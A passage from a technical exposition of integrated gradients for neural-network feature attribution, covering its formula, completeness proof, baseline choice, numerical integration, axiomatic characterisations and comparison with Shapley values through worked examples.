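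Finite differences have no such guarantee. Sundararajan and colleagues write that the chain rule fails for them in general. Along a single chain of units it does hold, because the intermediate changes cancel when we multiply the ratios. It fails when units combine several inputs, as in the paper's pair of networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

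The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1. In that case neither expression is positive, so both networks output 0. The two functions are therefore identical.

Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2. DeepLIFT applies this ratio to both features and gives x₁ a score of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and x₂ a score of −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. In g, the outer ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1. The input of the inner unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its ratio is 2/3. The scores are 3 × 2/3 = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Both pairs sum to 1, but they differ because the threshold of 1 reduces the magnitude of both scores in f and only that of x₁'s score in g.

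Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also treats the two networks differently, though this depends on how it handles biases, the constants added inside units. A rule that gives biases no share produces the same two splits as DeepLIFT. But Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original LRP rules, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, equal gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Gradient times input gives 3 and −1 for both networks, which respects implementation invariance. However, these scores sum to 2, while the output changed by 1.

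Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, also fail sensitivity on f because they discard negative signals during the backward pass. With x₁ fixed at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, but both methods give x₂ a score of zero because the signal that reaches it is negative.

### The formula

Integrated gradients keeps the derivative, and with it implementation invariance, but evaluates it along the whole line from the baseline to the input. For feature i,

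IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The number α is the position on the line. At α = 0 the point is the baseline x′, at α = 1 it is the input x, and at α = 0.5 every feature is halfway between its two values. The integral is the average derivative of the output with respect to feature i along the line, because α runs over an interval of length 1. The factor in front is the feature's change from the baseline, and multiplying by it converts the average derivative into an amount of output. A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline therefore gets an attribution of zero.

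For F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2, the point at α on the line from baseline to input is 2α. The derivative is 1 for α below 1/2 and 0 above it, so its average is 1/2, and IG = 2 × 1/2 = 1. In the two-feature example from Shrikumar and colleagues, both derivatives are 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each feature gets 0.5.

For the equivalent networks f and g, the point on the path at α is (3α, α). Both partial derivatives are zero until α = 1/2, and after that they are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. IG therefore attributes 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 to x₁ and 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5 to x₂ in both networks.

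### Completeness and its proof

In each of these examples, the attributions sum to the change in output. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write p(α) for the output at position α:

p(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

As α increases, each feature moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

p′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)]

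where the sum runs over all n features. Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the left, the fundamental theorem gives p(1) − p(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, each term becomes IGᵢ(x). Therefore

IG₁(x) + … + IGₙ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof requires a continuous function whose derivatives exist at almost every point of the line. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling normally satisfy this, since the line crosses their kinks at isolated points. In rare cases the line runs along a kink, as the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does for max(x₁, x₂). The result then depends on which gradient the software assigns there.

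Completeness implies the sensitivity axiom. If only one feature differs from the baseline, every other feature gets zero attribution, so that feature must receive the whole change in output. Together with other axioms, completeness also helps single out path methods, the class that includes IG.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, propose judging attribution methods by how far their results fall from the output they should explain. A method that claims to divide up the change in output should account for all of it, but a correct total is weak evidence that the division is right. For example, f and g compute the same function, but DeepLIFT's scores are 1.5 and −0.5 on f and 2 and −1 on g. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 1.

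The same argument can be used to divide the output among hidden units. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, expand the derivative inside the integral into a sum over every chain of units from input to output, which gives each chain its own contribution. The contributions of all chains that start at one input feature sum to that feature's IG score, and those of all chains that pass through one hidden unit sum to that unit's contribution. A feature can have an IG score of zero and still influence the output strongly through different chains, if their contributions cancel. Liu and colleagues found inputs for which this happens in a small network that computes a + b − ab, where the direct effect of feature a cancels its effect through a hidden unit.

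### A worked example with two features

The function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂² outputs 18 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the point at position α is (2α, 3α).

The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂², which equals 9α² on the line. The average of α² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average derivative is 3, and IG₁ = 2 × 3 = 6.

The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2x₁x₂, which equals 12α² on the line. Its average is 4, so IG₂ = 3 × 4 = 12.

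The two attributions sum to 18, as completeness requires. IG attributes twice as much to x₂ as to x₁, although the derivative at the input is only a third larger for x₂ (12 compared with 9). This 1 to 2 ratio comes from the exponents. When a function is a product of powers and the baseline is zero, IG always divides the output in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ would receive a third of the output at any input. At (100, 1), for example, the output is 100, and IG attributes about 33 to x₁ and about 67 to x₂.

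### The original advice on baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues give two conditions for a good baseline. The first is that the model's output at the baseline should be close to zero. By completeness, the attributions then sum to roughly F(x), so we can read them as dividing up the prediction itself instead of a difference between two predictions.

The second condition is that the baseline should carry no signal, which a near-zero score alone doesn't ensure. An attacker can imperceptibly change a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If this image were the baseline for explaining an "elephant" prediction, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope and the attacker's changes. According to the paper, they should reflect properties of the input only.

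The black image meets both conditions. Random noise contains no objects either, but the paper suggests that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, the baseline is the all-zero embedding. No word has this embedding, so the baseline is not a valid input. However, training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, and zero is the limit of that tendency. In the baseline for the paper's translation model, all embeddings are set to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

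The first condition is sometimes hard to meet. Class probabilities sum to 1, so a baseline cannot have a near-zero score for every class. In a two-class problem, a baseline that scores 0.02 for "cat" scores 0.98 for "dog". Cui and Fan found that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores when it receives a black image. Completeness still holds in these cases, but the attributions sum to the difference between the input's output and a non-zero baseline output. Later researchers have also criticised the black baseline because black pixels in the input get zero attribution, whatever their role in the prediction.

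The points between the baseline and the input raise a similar question, because a photograph at 10% brightness or a tenth of a molecule is not a normal input. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues argued that image networks were probably trained on some dark photographs. For other networks, they speculated that scaling the input up from a suitable baseline turns on the ReLUs one after another, so the path covers most of the events that lead to the prediction.

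### Computing the integral

For most networks the integral has no usable formula, so software replaces it with an average over m points. The procedure is short:

1. Choose the output F and a baseline x′, and check the value of F(x′).
2. Place m points on the line from x′ to x.
3. Compute the gradient of F at each point by backpropagation.
4. Average the gradients feature by feature, and multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
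5. Add up the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If they differ by too much, increase m and repeat.

The points don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many of them in one batch. Integrated gradients requires m gradients, compared with one for the derivative measures or a single backward pass for DeepLIFT.

The 2017 paper divides the line into m equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each. On the one-ReLU example with 4 steps, these points are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. If the software sets the derivative at the kink to zero, only the first point has slope 1, and the estimate is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, half the true value of 1. With 20 steps the estimate is 0.9, and with 300 it is about 0.993. Taking the gradient at the middle of each of the 4 steps instead, at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, gives exactly 1. This is partly luck, because with 5 steps one midpoint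 falls on the kink and the estimate is 0.8.

On a smooth function, the choice of points matters more predictably. For x₁x₂² at (2, 3), where the exact answer is 6 and 12:

| Rule | Gradients | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of each step | 4 | 8.44 | 16.88 | 25.31 |
| Trapezoid (average of both ends of each step) | 5 | 6.19 | 12.38 | 18.56 |
| Middle of each step | 4 | 5.91 | 11.81 | 17.72 |
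| Gauss–Legendre | 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

The first rule overshoots because the derivatives grow along the line and the rule always samples the high end of each step. Gauss–Legendre integration uses unevenly spaced points with fixed weights, and with m points it is exact for polynomials up to degree 2m − 1. The derivatives here have degree 2 in α, so two points are enough.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, designed graph networks to exploit this. They replaced ReLUs and normalisation layers with polynomial operations, so that the derivative along the line has a known maximum degree. For a four-block network the degree is at most 15, and 8 gradients gave the integral to within rounding error. Accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of standard networks on four datasets and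 slightly above it on the fifth. The guarantee covers only logits, since the softmax is not a polynomial, and does not apply to networks with ReLUs.

### Integration error and cost in practice

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total attribution within 5% of the change in output, and they advise checking this each time. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear.

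Later measurements fall mostly in the upper part of these ranges. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, tested an image classifier on about 40,000 photographs. The total attribution differed from the change in output by an average of 71% with 16 points, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128. The error roughly halves when the number of points doubles, as theory predicts for a rule that samples one end of each step. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the same rate for its variant of the method. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, chose 128 steps for an older image network after comparing the resulting attributions with those from 300 steps.

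Language models tend to need more steps. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the error levelled off at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, and the researchers used 1,000 for Qwen. Using many baselines multiplies the number of gradients to compute. *XU-RS* (2026) describes a calculation with 128 baselines, of which 123 needed 512 points each and five needed 2,048, for a total of 73,216 gradients.

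Checking the total can also miss errors, because an overestimate for one feature can cancel an underestimate for another. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured these errors by computing IG exactly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient along the line is constant between kinks. Their algorithm finds every kink on the line, takes one gradient per piece and weights it by the length of the piece. When they chose the number of steps for the usual approximation by checking the total, the resulting attributions still differed from the exact ones by an average of 24%, 25% and 45% on three small image networks.

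Excluding images that needed more than 1,000 points, the usual rule needed about 137, 150 and 269 points on the three networks to get reliably within 5% of the exact attributions. The trapezoid rule needed 92, 92 and 223, although it did worse on some images. The exact method took 2,600 to 14,000 gradients per image, so it is more useful for calibrating the number of steps on a test set than for routine work.

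Another check that takes little computation is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based weather models, reports the correlation between attributions from m and 2m steps alongside the error in the total, and recommends 8 steps for quick local use. The error in the total reveals problems that the correlation misses, such as inflation of every score by the same factor, which the end-of-step rule causes for x₁x₂².

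Placing the points better also reduces the number of gradients needed. Swain and Singhi found that the derivatives of their image classifier change fastest at about α = 0.1, where the picture becomes bright enough to recognise. They chose the positions of the points using 200 images and reused them for all other images. This reduced the mismatch from 71% to 40% with 16 points, but gave almost no improvement with 128. In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023), tightening the permitted error from 0.02 to 0.005 made evenly spaced IG 3.3 times slower and unevenly spaced IG 2.3 to 2.5 times slower.

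## Mathematical evidence: which axioms single out integrated gradients

### Path methods and cost sharing

Integrated gradients (IG) follows the straight line from baseline to input, but the completeness proof works for other routes too. Let γ(t) be the point on a route at time t, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The path method for that route gives feature i the score

∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point γ(t)] × γᵢ′(t) dt

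where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i changes. On the straight line, every feature moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the formula becomes the one for IG.

The route can change the scores substantially. For x₁x₂² at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives 6 and 12. If we instead raise x₁ to 2 and then x₂ to 3, the output stays at 0 during the first step, because x₂ is still 0, and rises to 18 during the second, so the scores are 0 and 18. Raising x₂ first gives 18 and 0. All three pairs sum to 18 and depend only on derivatives, so we can't choose between them using completeness and implementation invariance.

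Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley derived the IG formula in 1974, before it was used on neural networks. They derived it for games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone, and economists then used it to divide shared costs. Suppose two towns share a water system, and F(x₁, x₂) is the cost of supplying them with x₁ and x₂ litres. The Aumann–Shapley rule scales both demands up together from zero and averages each town's marginal cost along the way. That average is the town's price per litre. Multiplying it by the town's demand gives the town's bill, which is its IG attribution with a baseline of zero.

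### The argument from 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues used the cost-sharing literature to argue that IG is the natural choice among attribution methods. Besides completeness and implementation invariance, they assume linearity and the dummy axiom. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to equal the same weighted sum of the individual models' attributions. This is easy to accept for an ensemble that averages the outputs of several networks. The dummy axiom requires zero attribution for any feature on which the model does not depend.

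For differentiable models, these two axioms imply that a feature's attribution can depend on the model only through the derivative with respect to that feature, even if the method never computes a gradient. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove this in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Suppose F and G have the same derivative with respect to xᵢ everywhere. Then F − G does not depend on xᵢ, so the dummy axiom gives xᵢ a score of zero for F − G, and by linearity xᵢ has the same score in F as in G.

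The first step of the 2017 argument is the claim, based on a theorem Friedman published in 2004, that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and the dummy axiom. The second step uses symmetry to single out the straight-line path. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, as in sigmoid(x₁ + x₂). A method preserves symmetry if it gives such features equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. According to the paper's theorem, IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

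### Paths that double back

Friedman's theorem is about cost sharing, and it assumes that the cost is zero when all demands are zero, that the cost never falls when a demand rises, and that no share is negative. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. Without Friedman's restrictions, some methods that his theorem excludes also satisfy the axioms.

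Lundstrom and colleagues give a short counterexample using F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Their path runs from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). The output rises by 1 while x₁ moves and falls by 1 while x₂ returns to 0, so the scores are 1 and −1. This method satisfies all four axioms, but Friedman's theorem allows only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, and averages of such paths. Every monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) keeps x₂ at 0, so these methods give both features a score of zero. The 2017 paper describes its paths as monotone in passing but leaves the condition out of its formal definition.

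Paths with detours can also violate the sensitivity axiom. On x₁(1 − x₂), the same route attributes the whole change of 1 to x₂, although only x₁ differs between baseline and input. Completeness therefore guarantees the sensitivity axiom for monotone paths but not for all paths.

The theorem would still fail if the sensitivity axiom were added to the list. Another path from the same paper goes once around the edges of the rectangle between baseline and input, then follows the diagonal. For x₁x₂² at (2, 3), the path visits (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 3), (0, 3), (0, 0) and finally (2, 3). On the loop, x₂ gains 18 and x₁ loses 18. The diagonal adds the usual 6 to x₁ and 12 to x₂, so the totals are −12 for x₁ and 30 for x₂. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the rectangle shrinks to a line segment and that feature receives the whole change in output, so the method also satisfies the sensitivity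 axiom.

To exclude such methods, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no attribution may be negative. The score of −12 violates this axiom, because x₁x₂² never falls as the features move from (0, 0) to (2, 3). Only monotone path methods and averages of them satisfy the new axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. Lundstrom and colleagues prove this by adding a linear function to the network, steep enough that the sum never decreases, applying Friedman's theorem to the sum, and using linearity to subtract the linear part. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths do not run along kinks.

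Non-decreasing positivity is persuasive for networks as well as for costs. If a credit model's score never falls when income or savings rise, income should not receive a negative attribution for an applicant whose income and savings are both above the baseline. The axiom is less persuasive for hidden units, because their values can rise and then fall as the input moves along a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues note that a common way of scoring hidden units integrates along the path these values follow.

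They also found the same error in two 2020 claims, one by Xu and colleagues about path methods and one by Sundararajan and Najmi about IG, and repaired the arguments with the same axiom. They left open whether every method that meets the original four axioms is an average of paths if the paths are allowed to double back.

### What symmetry leaves open

The core of the symmetry step is sound. For F = x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. A path that lies below the diagonal favours x₂, although the two features are symmetric. A path that crosses the diagonal could still make the two areas equal, so the proof uses a function that is flat except on one stretch where the path is off the diagonal.

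The proof works only when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value. If two pixels have brightness 0.2 and 0.7, symmetry places no condition on the path from baseline to input. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out this gap and gave a counterexample, a path that is straight when the values match and curved when they don't. They call the counterexample artificial and would keep straight lines unless there is a justification for another path. Their path also doubles back for some inputs, such as (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), although they describe it as monotone.

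A path from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, avoids that flaw. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and feature i moves according to

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^p, where p = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Along the curved path, features that move the same distance change at the same rate, so the method preserves symmetry. Features that move a shorter distance change earlier. For the function x₁x₂² at (1, 0.5) with baseline zero, the output is 1/4, and IG gives 1/12 to x₁ and 1/6 to x₂. The curved path reverses this ranking, giving 1/6 to x₁ and 1/12 to x₂.

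Even a stronger symmetry axiom does not single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried requiring that, for a symmetric function, swapping two features' values in both the input and the baseline must swap their attributions. A method can satisfy this axiom using a path with a right-angled corner for one input, as long as it uses the mirror image of that path for the swapped input.

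Some practical methods preserve symmetry without a straight path by adapting the path to the model. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that symmetric features with equal starting values move at equal rates under its rule. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) makes a similar argument for its own paths, while repeating the 2017 claim that only the straight path preserves symmetry for every function. These methods generally do not satisfy linearity, because F, G and F + G may each have a different path.

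### Axioms that do single out integrated gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list several sets of axioms that leave only IG:

| Methods considered | Axioms |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single monotone path | symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
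| All methods with a baseline, smooth functions only | monomial rule, continuity |

Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when we change a feature's scale or zero point in the model, the input and the baseline together. For example, converting a temperature feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius in all three must not change the attributions.

This axiom extends the symmetry argument to features that start or end at different values. If every feature differs from its baseline value, we can rescale them all so that the baseline becomes 0 and the input becomes 1. All features then start equal and end equal, so symmetry requires every pair to stay equal along the path. The only such path is the diagonal, which becomes the straight line in the original units. The curved path fails the axiom because its shape depends on how far each feature moves, which changes with the units.

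Affine scale invariance suits networks well, since attribution scores should not depend on whether software stores brightness from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. The restriction to a single path is the weaker part of this characterisation, because the Shapley value averages many monotone paths and also satisfies both axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use single paths because they need the least computation, which is a good practical reason but does not make their scores more accurate.

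Proportionality removes that restriction. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution must be proportional to its value. This is fair for the two towns because every litre should have the same price if the cost depends only on the total amount of water. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems more sensible for costs than for models.

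For the single unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (1, 3), the output is 1, and IG gives 1/4 to x₁ and 3/4 to x₂, in proportion to their values. But neither feature alone exceeds the threshold of 3, so one could equally say that both were necessary and deserve half each. Assuming proportionality rules out the equal split without proving it wrong.

Symmetric monotonicity applies when the slope of G with respect to xⱼ is at least as large as the slope of F with respect to xᵢ at every point between baseline and input. It requires xⱼ's attribution in G, divided by the distance xⱼ moves from baseline to input, to be at least as large as xᵢ's attribution in F, divided by the distance xᵢ moves. A feature that doesn't move gets zero attribution.

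In the running example, this determines the attribution to x₁. The slope of x₁x₂² with respect to x₁ is x₂², which is also the slope of x₂³/3 with respect to x₂, so the two attributions per unit must be equal. At (2, 3), x₂³/3 equals 9, and completeness and the dummy axiom assign all of it to x₂, which is 3 per unit. So x₁ must also receive 3 per unit in x₁x₂², or 2 × 3 = 6, which matches IG's attribution.

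Young used this axiom in 1985 in a paper on producers' incentives, where it makes sense that a division with lower marginal costs should not pay a higher price per unit. The incentive argument doesn't apply to pixels, but part of the axiom is still reasonable for networks. If we make a model steeper in one feature everywhere, that feature's score per unit should not fall. The comparison between different features is harder to defend, because it treats a slope per year of age as equal to a slope per dollar of income whenever the two numbers match.

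The dummy axiom assigns zero attribution to any variable the model does not use. Suppose income affects a person's debt, and a model uses debt but not income. Income then gets zero, which is right for explaining what the model computes, but someone asking what caused an applicant's low score might want to give income some credit. *Causal Integrated Gradients* adds factors that depend on a causal graph and never on the model. It keeps completeness, linearity, implementation invariance, the sensitivity axiom and symmetry, some only under extra conditions, but it does not satisfy every axiom of ordinary path methods.

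### The monomial rule

The monomial rule is the earlier observation that, with a baseline of zero, IG divides a product of powers, or monomial, in proportion to the exponents. To derive it, let

F(x) = x₁^(m₁) × … × xₙ^(mₙ)

and let M be the sum of the exponents. Differentiating with respect to xᵢ brings down a factor mᵢ and lowers that exponent by one, so the derivative at the input is mᵢF(x)/xᵢ. At position α on the line, every feature is α times its final value. The derivative is a product of M − 1 such values, so it equals α^(M−1) × mᵢF(x)/xᵢ. The average of α^(M−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/M. Multiplying the average derivative by xᵢ gives

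IGᵢ = (mᵢ/M) × F(x)

For x₁x₂² at (2, 3), M is 3 and F(x) is 18, which gives the familiar 6 and 12.

The rule extends to other smooth functions through their Taylor series, which are sums of monomials in the distances from the baseline. The continuity axiom in the table requires the attributions of longer and longer partial sums to approach those of the full function. Under this axiom, the monomial rule determines every score.

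Moving the baseline changes the monomials. With baseline (1, 1), write u = x₁ − 1 and v = x₂ − 1, so that

x₁x₂² = 1 + u + 2v + 2uv + v² + uv²

At (2, 3), u = 1 and v = 2, so each of the last four terms equals 4. IG gives x₁ all of u, half of 2uv and a third of uv², a total of 4.33. It gives x₂ the remaining 12.67, and the two scores sum to 17, the change in output.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the rule with an extreme case. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, while an equal split does not reflect that x₁ enters the product a hundred times. This is convincing if x₁ can vary smoothly. But suppose the features are yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0. The models x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² then give the same output for every possible input, yet IG gives the features 1/2 each in the first and 1/3 and 2/3 in the second, entirely because of fractional inputs that can never occur.

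### Comparison with the Shapley value

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature switches from baseline to input, taken over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time. Each order corresponds to a monotone path along the edges of the box between baseline and input. For x₁x₂² at (2, 3), the two orders give attributions of (0, 18) and (18, 0), so each feature's Shapley value is 9.

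Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley value on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller value, so the output equals x₁ and IG gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley value raises the features one at a time and averages over both orders. The output stays at 0 until the second feature is raised, so that feature gets the full 1, and each feature averages 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Lowering x₂ from 3 to 1 doesn't change the output, which favours IG's answer, but removing x₂ lowers the output to 0, which favours Shapley's.

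The two methods differ in whether a feature moves in one jump or in many small steps. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) divides each feature's change into m equal steps and treats every step as a separate player in the Shapley calculation. With m = 1, the features in an interaction share its effect equally. As m grows, the result approaches IG. For x₁x₂² at (2, 3), the scores are 9 and 9 with one step, 7.5 and 10.5 with two, and 6.3 and 11.7 with ten. On a dataset of German loan applicants, dividing the changes into steps altered the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases.

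Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The data can still narrow the choice. If features can only be present or absent, small changes to them have no meaning and the Shapley value is easier to justify. If features vary continuously, a method that ignores the values between the baseline and the input discards information about the model. Both methods may evaluate the network on unfamiliar inputs. The Shapley value mixes features of the input with features of the baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues suspect could produce artefacts.

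Analysts often choose between the methods based on how much computation each requires. An image of 100 by 100 grey pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000 factorial ways. Analysts can sample a few orders at random, but each one still takes about 10,000 evaluations of the network, far more than the number of gradients IG usually needs.

Both methods are linear. Linearity is persuasive as a rule for averaging models, but it also allows very different models to share an attribution. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) considers the order in which adding players raises the payoff fastest. It proves that, with three or more players, one can alter a game so that a different group of orders becomes best while every Shapley value stays the same. The paper traces this to linearity, because adding any game whose Shapley values are all zero leaves the scores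 unchanged. IG has the same weakness. At the input (1, 1) with baseline zero, adding 100(x₁ − x₂)² to a model changes no IG score, because the added function's gradient is zero along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Yet it changes the model's output by 100 at (1, 0).

### Ties and undefined scores

The characterisations apply only where IG exists. It does not exist for max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), because the function is not differentiable where x₁ = x₂, which holds along the whole line between the two points. The same problem arises when two equally bright pixels feed a max unit and the baseline is black, since the pixels stay equal along the whole path.

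Software still returns scores, but they depend on how we write the maximum. If the software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives scores of 0 and 1, while ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives 1 and 0. Both programs compute the same function, so the computed scores violate implementation invariance as well as symmetry. Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, gives each input a score of 1/2, which is also its Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG scores for smoothed networks converge to those of the original network, but only when the line avoids such kinks almost everywhere.

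Lerma and Lucas found a related flaw in the 2017 conditions for completeness, which require a continuous function with derivatives almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets these conditions, but it is flat at almost every point and still rises from 0 to 1, so its derivatives integrate to 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas instead require that the output change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in input, and that the function be differentiable at almost every point of the path. Common ReLU networks meet the first requirement, but the tied maximum fails the second.

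### Dividing the change along a fixed path

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of path from the division of credit along it. For a fixed smooth path, it shows that the path-method formula is the only way to divide the change in output among the features under five assumptions. The first four are completeness, linearity, a version of the dummy axiom, and that the speed of travel along the path makes no difference. The fifth is that a feature's score depends only on its own trace, which is the output's derivative with respect to that feature times the feature's speed at each moment.

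The argument relies mainly on the assumption that a feature's score depends only on its trace. Suppose there is another model in which feature i has the same trace as in the original and every other feature has a trace of zero. In that model, the dummy axiom assigns zero to the other features, so by completeness feature i receives the whole change in output, which is the integral of its trace. Feature i must then receive the same amount in the original model, because its trace is the same. Such a model may not exist if the path crosses itself, because the traces at the crossing point must be consistent with a single gradient.

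The theorem supports the formula inside IG but doesn't justify the choice of a straight-line path. Zhang and colleagues choose the path using a principle from outside the axioms, optimal transport from a reference distribution to the data distribution. In the ideal case, each input's path is again a straight line, but it starts from a reference point matched to that input instead of a fixed baseline.

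## How integrated gradients and the derivative measures are related

Integrated gradients (IG) averages derivatives along a line and keeps their signs. The older measures take absolute values or squares, at one input or over a dataset. Two links between them follow from the definitions. One is a bound that uses a standard inequality, and the other is a limit in which the baseline approaches the input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* proves a third link for functions that scale in a simple way.

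### A bound from squared derivatives

IG multiplies a feature's change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, by its average derivative along the line. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so

IGᵢ² ≤ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² × [average of (∂F/∂xᵢ)² along the line]

The two sides differ by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² times the variance of the derivative along the line. They are equal only if the feature does not change or the derivative is constant along the line, except at isolated points.

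For the function x₁x₂² at the input (2, 3) with a zero baseline, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 9α² along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Its average is 3 and the average of its square is 16.2, so IG₁² is (2 × 3)² = 36 and the bound is 2² × 16.2 = 64.8. For x₂, IG₂² is 144 and the bound is 259.2.

The two sides can differ much more when the derivative changes sign. The function

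F(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

rises from 0 with slope 1 until x = 1 and then falls with slope −1. At x = 2 with baseline 0, both outputs are 0, so IG is zero. The squared derivative is 1 along the whole line, so its average is 1 and the bound is 4. If x is a dose of fertiliser and F the predicted gain in crop yield, the zero is correct, because a double dose gains no more than none. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model ignores fertiliser.

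Similarly, |IGᵢ| is at most |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| times the average absolute derivative along the line. The two sides of this bound are equal whenever the derivative keeps the same sign, as it does for x₁x₂². In the fertiliser example, |IGᵢ| is 0 and the bound is 2. Software already computes these derivatives for IG, so an analyst can compare the two numbers with almost no extra computation to see how much the positive and negative derivatives cancelled.

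Neither bound constrains the derivative at the input itself. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the derivative is zero and IG is 1. Averaging derivatives over a dataset can also miss places where the function is steep along the line from the baseline to the input, if no data lie there.

### Baselines close to the input

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) separates methods that measure the response to infinitesimal changes from methods that divide up the difference in output from a baseline. The two groups are connected because IG divided by the distance from the baseline to the input is the average slope between them, which approaches the derivative as the baseline moves towards the input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate saturation with F(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the derivative is 0.034. For this function, the average slope is 0.993 with a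 baseline of 0, 0.151 with 0.5, and 0.035 with 0.99.

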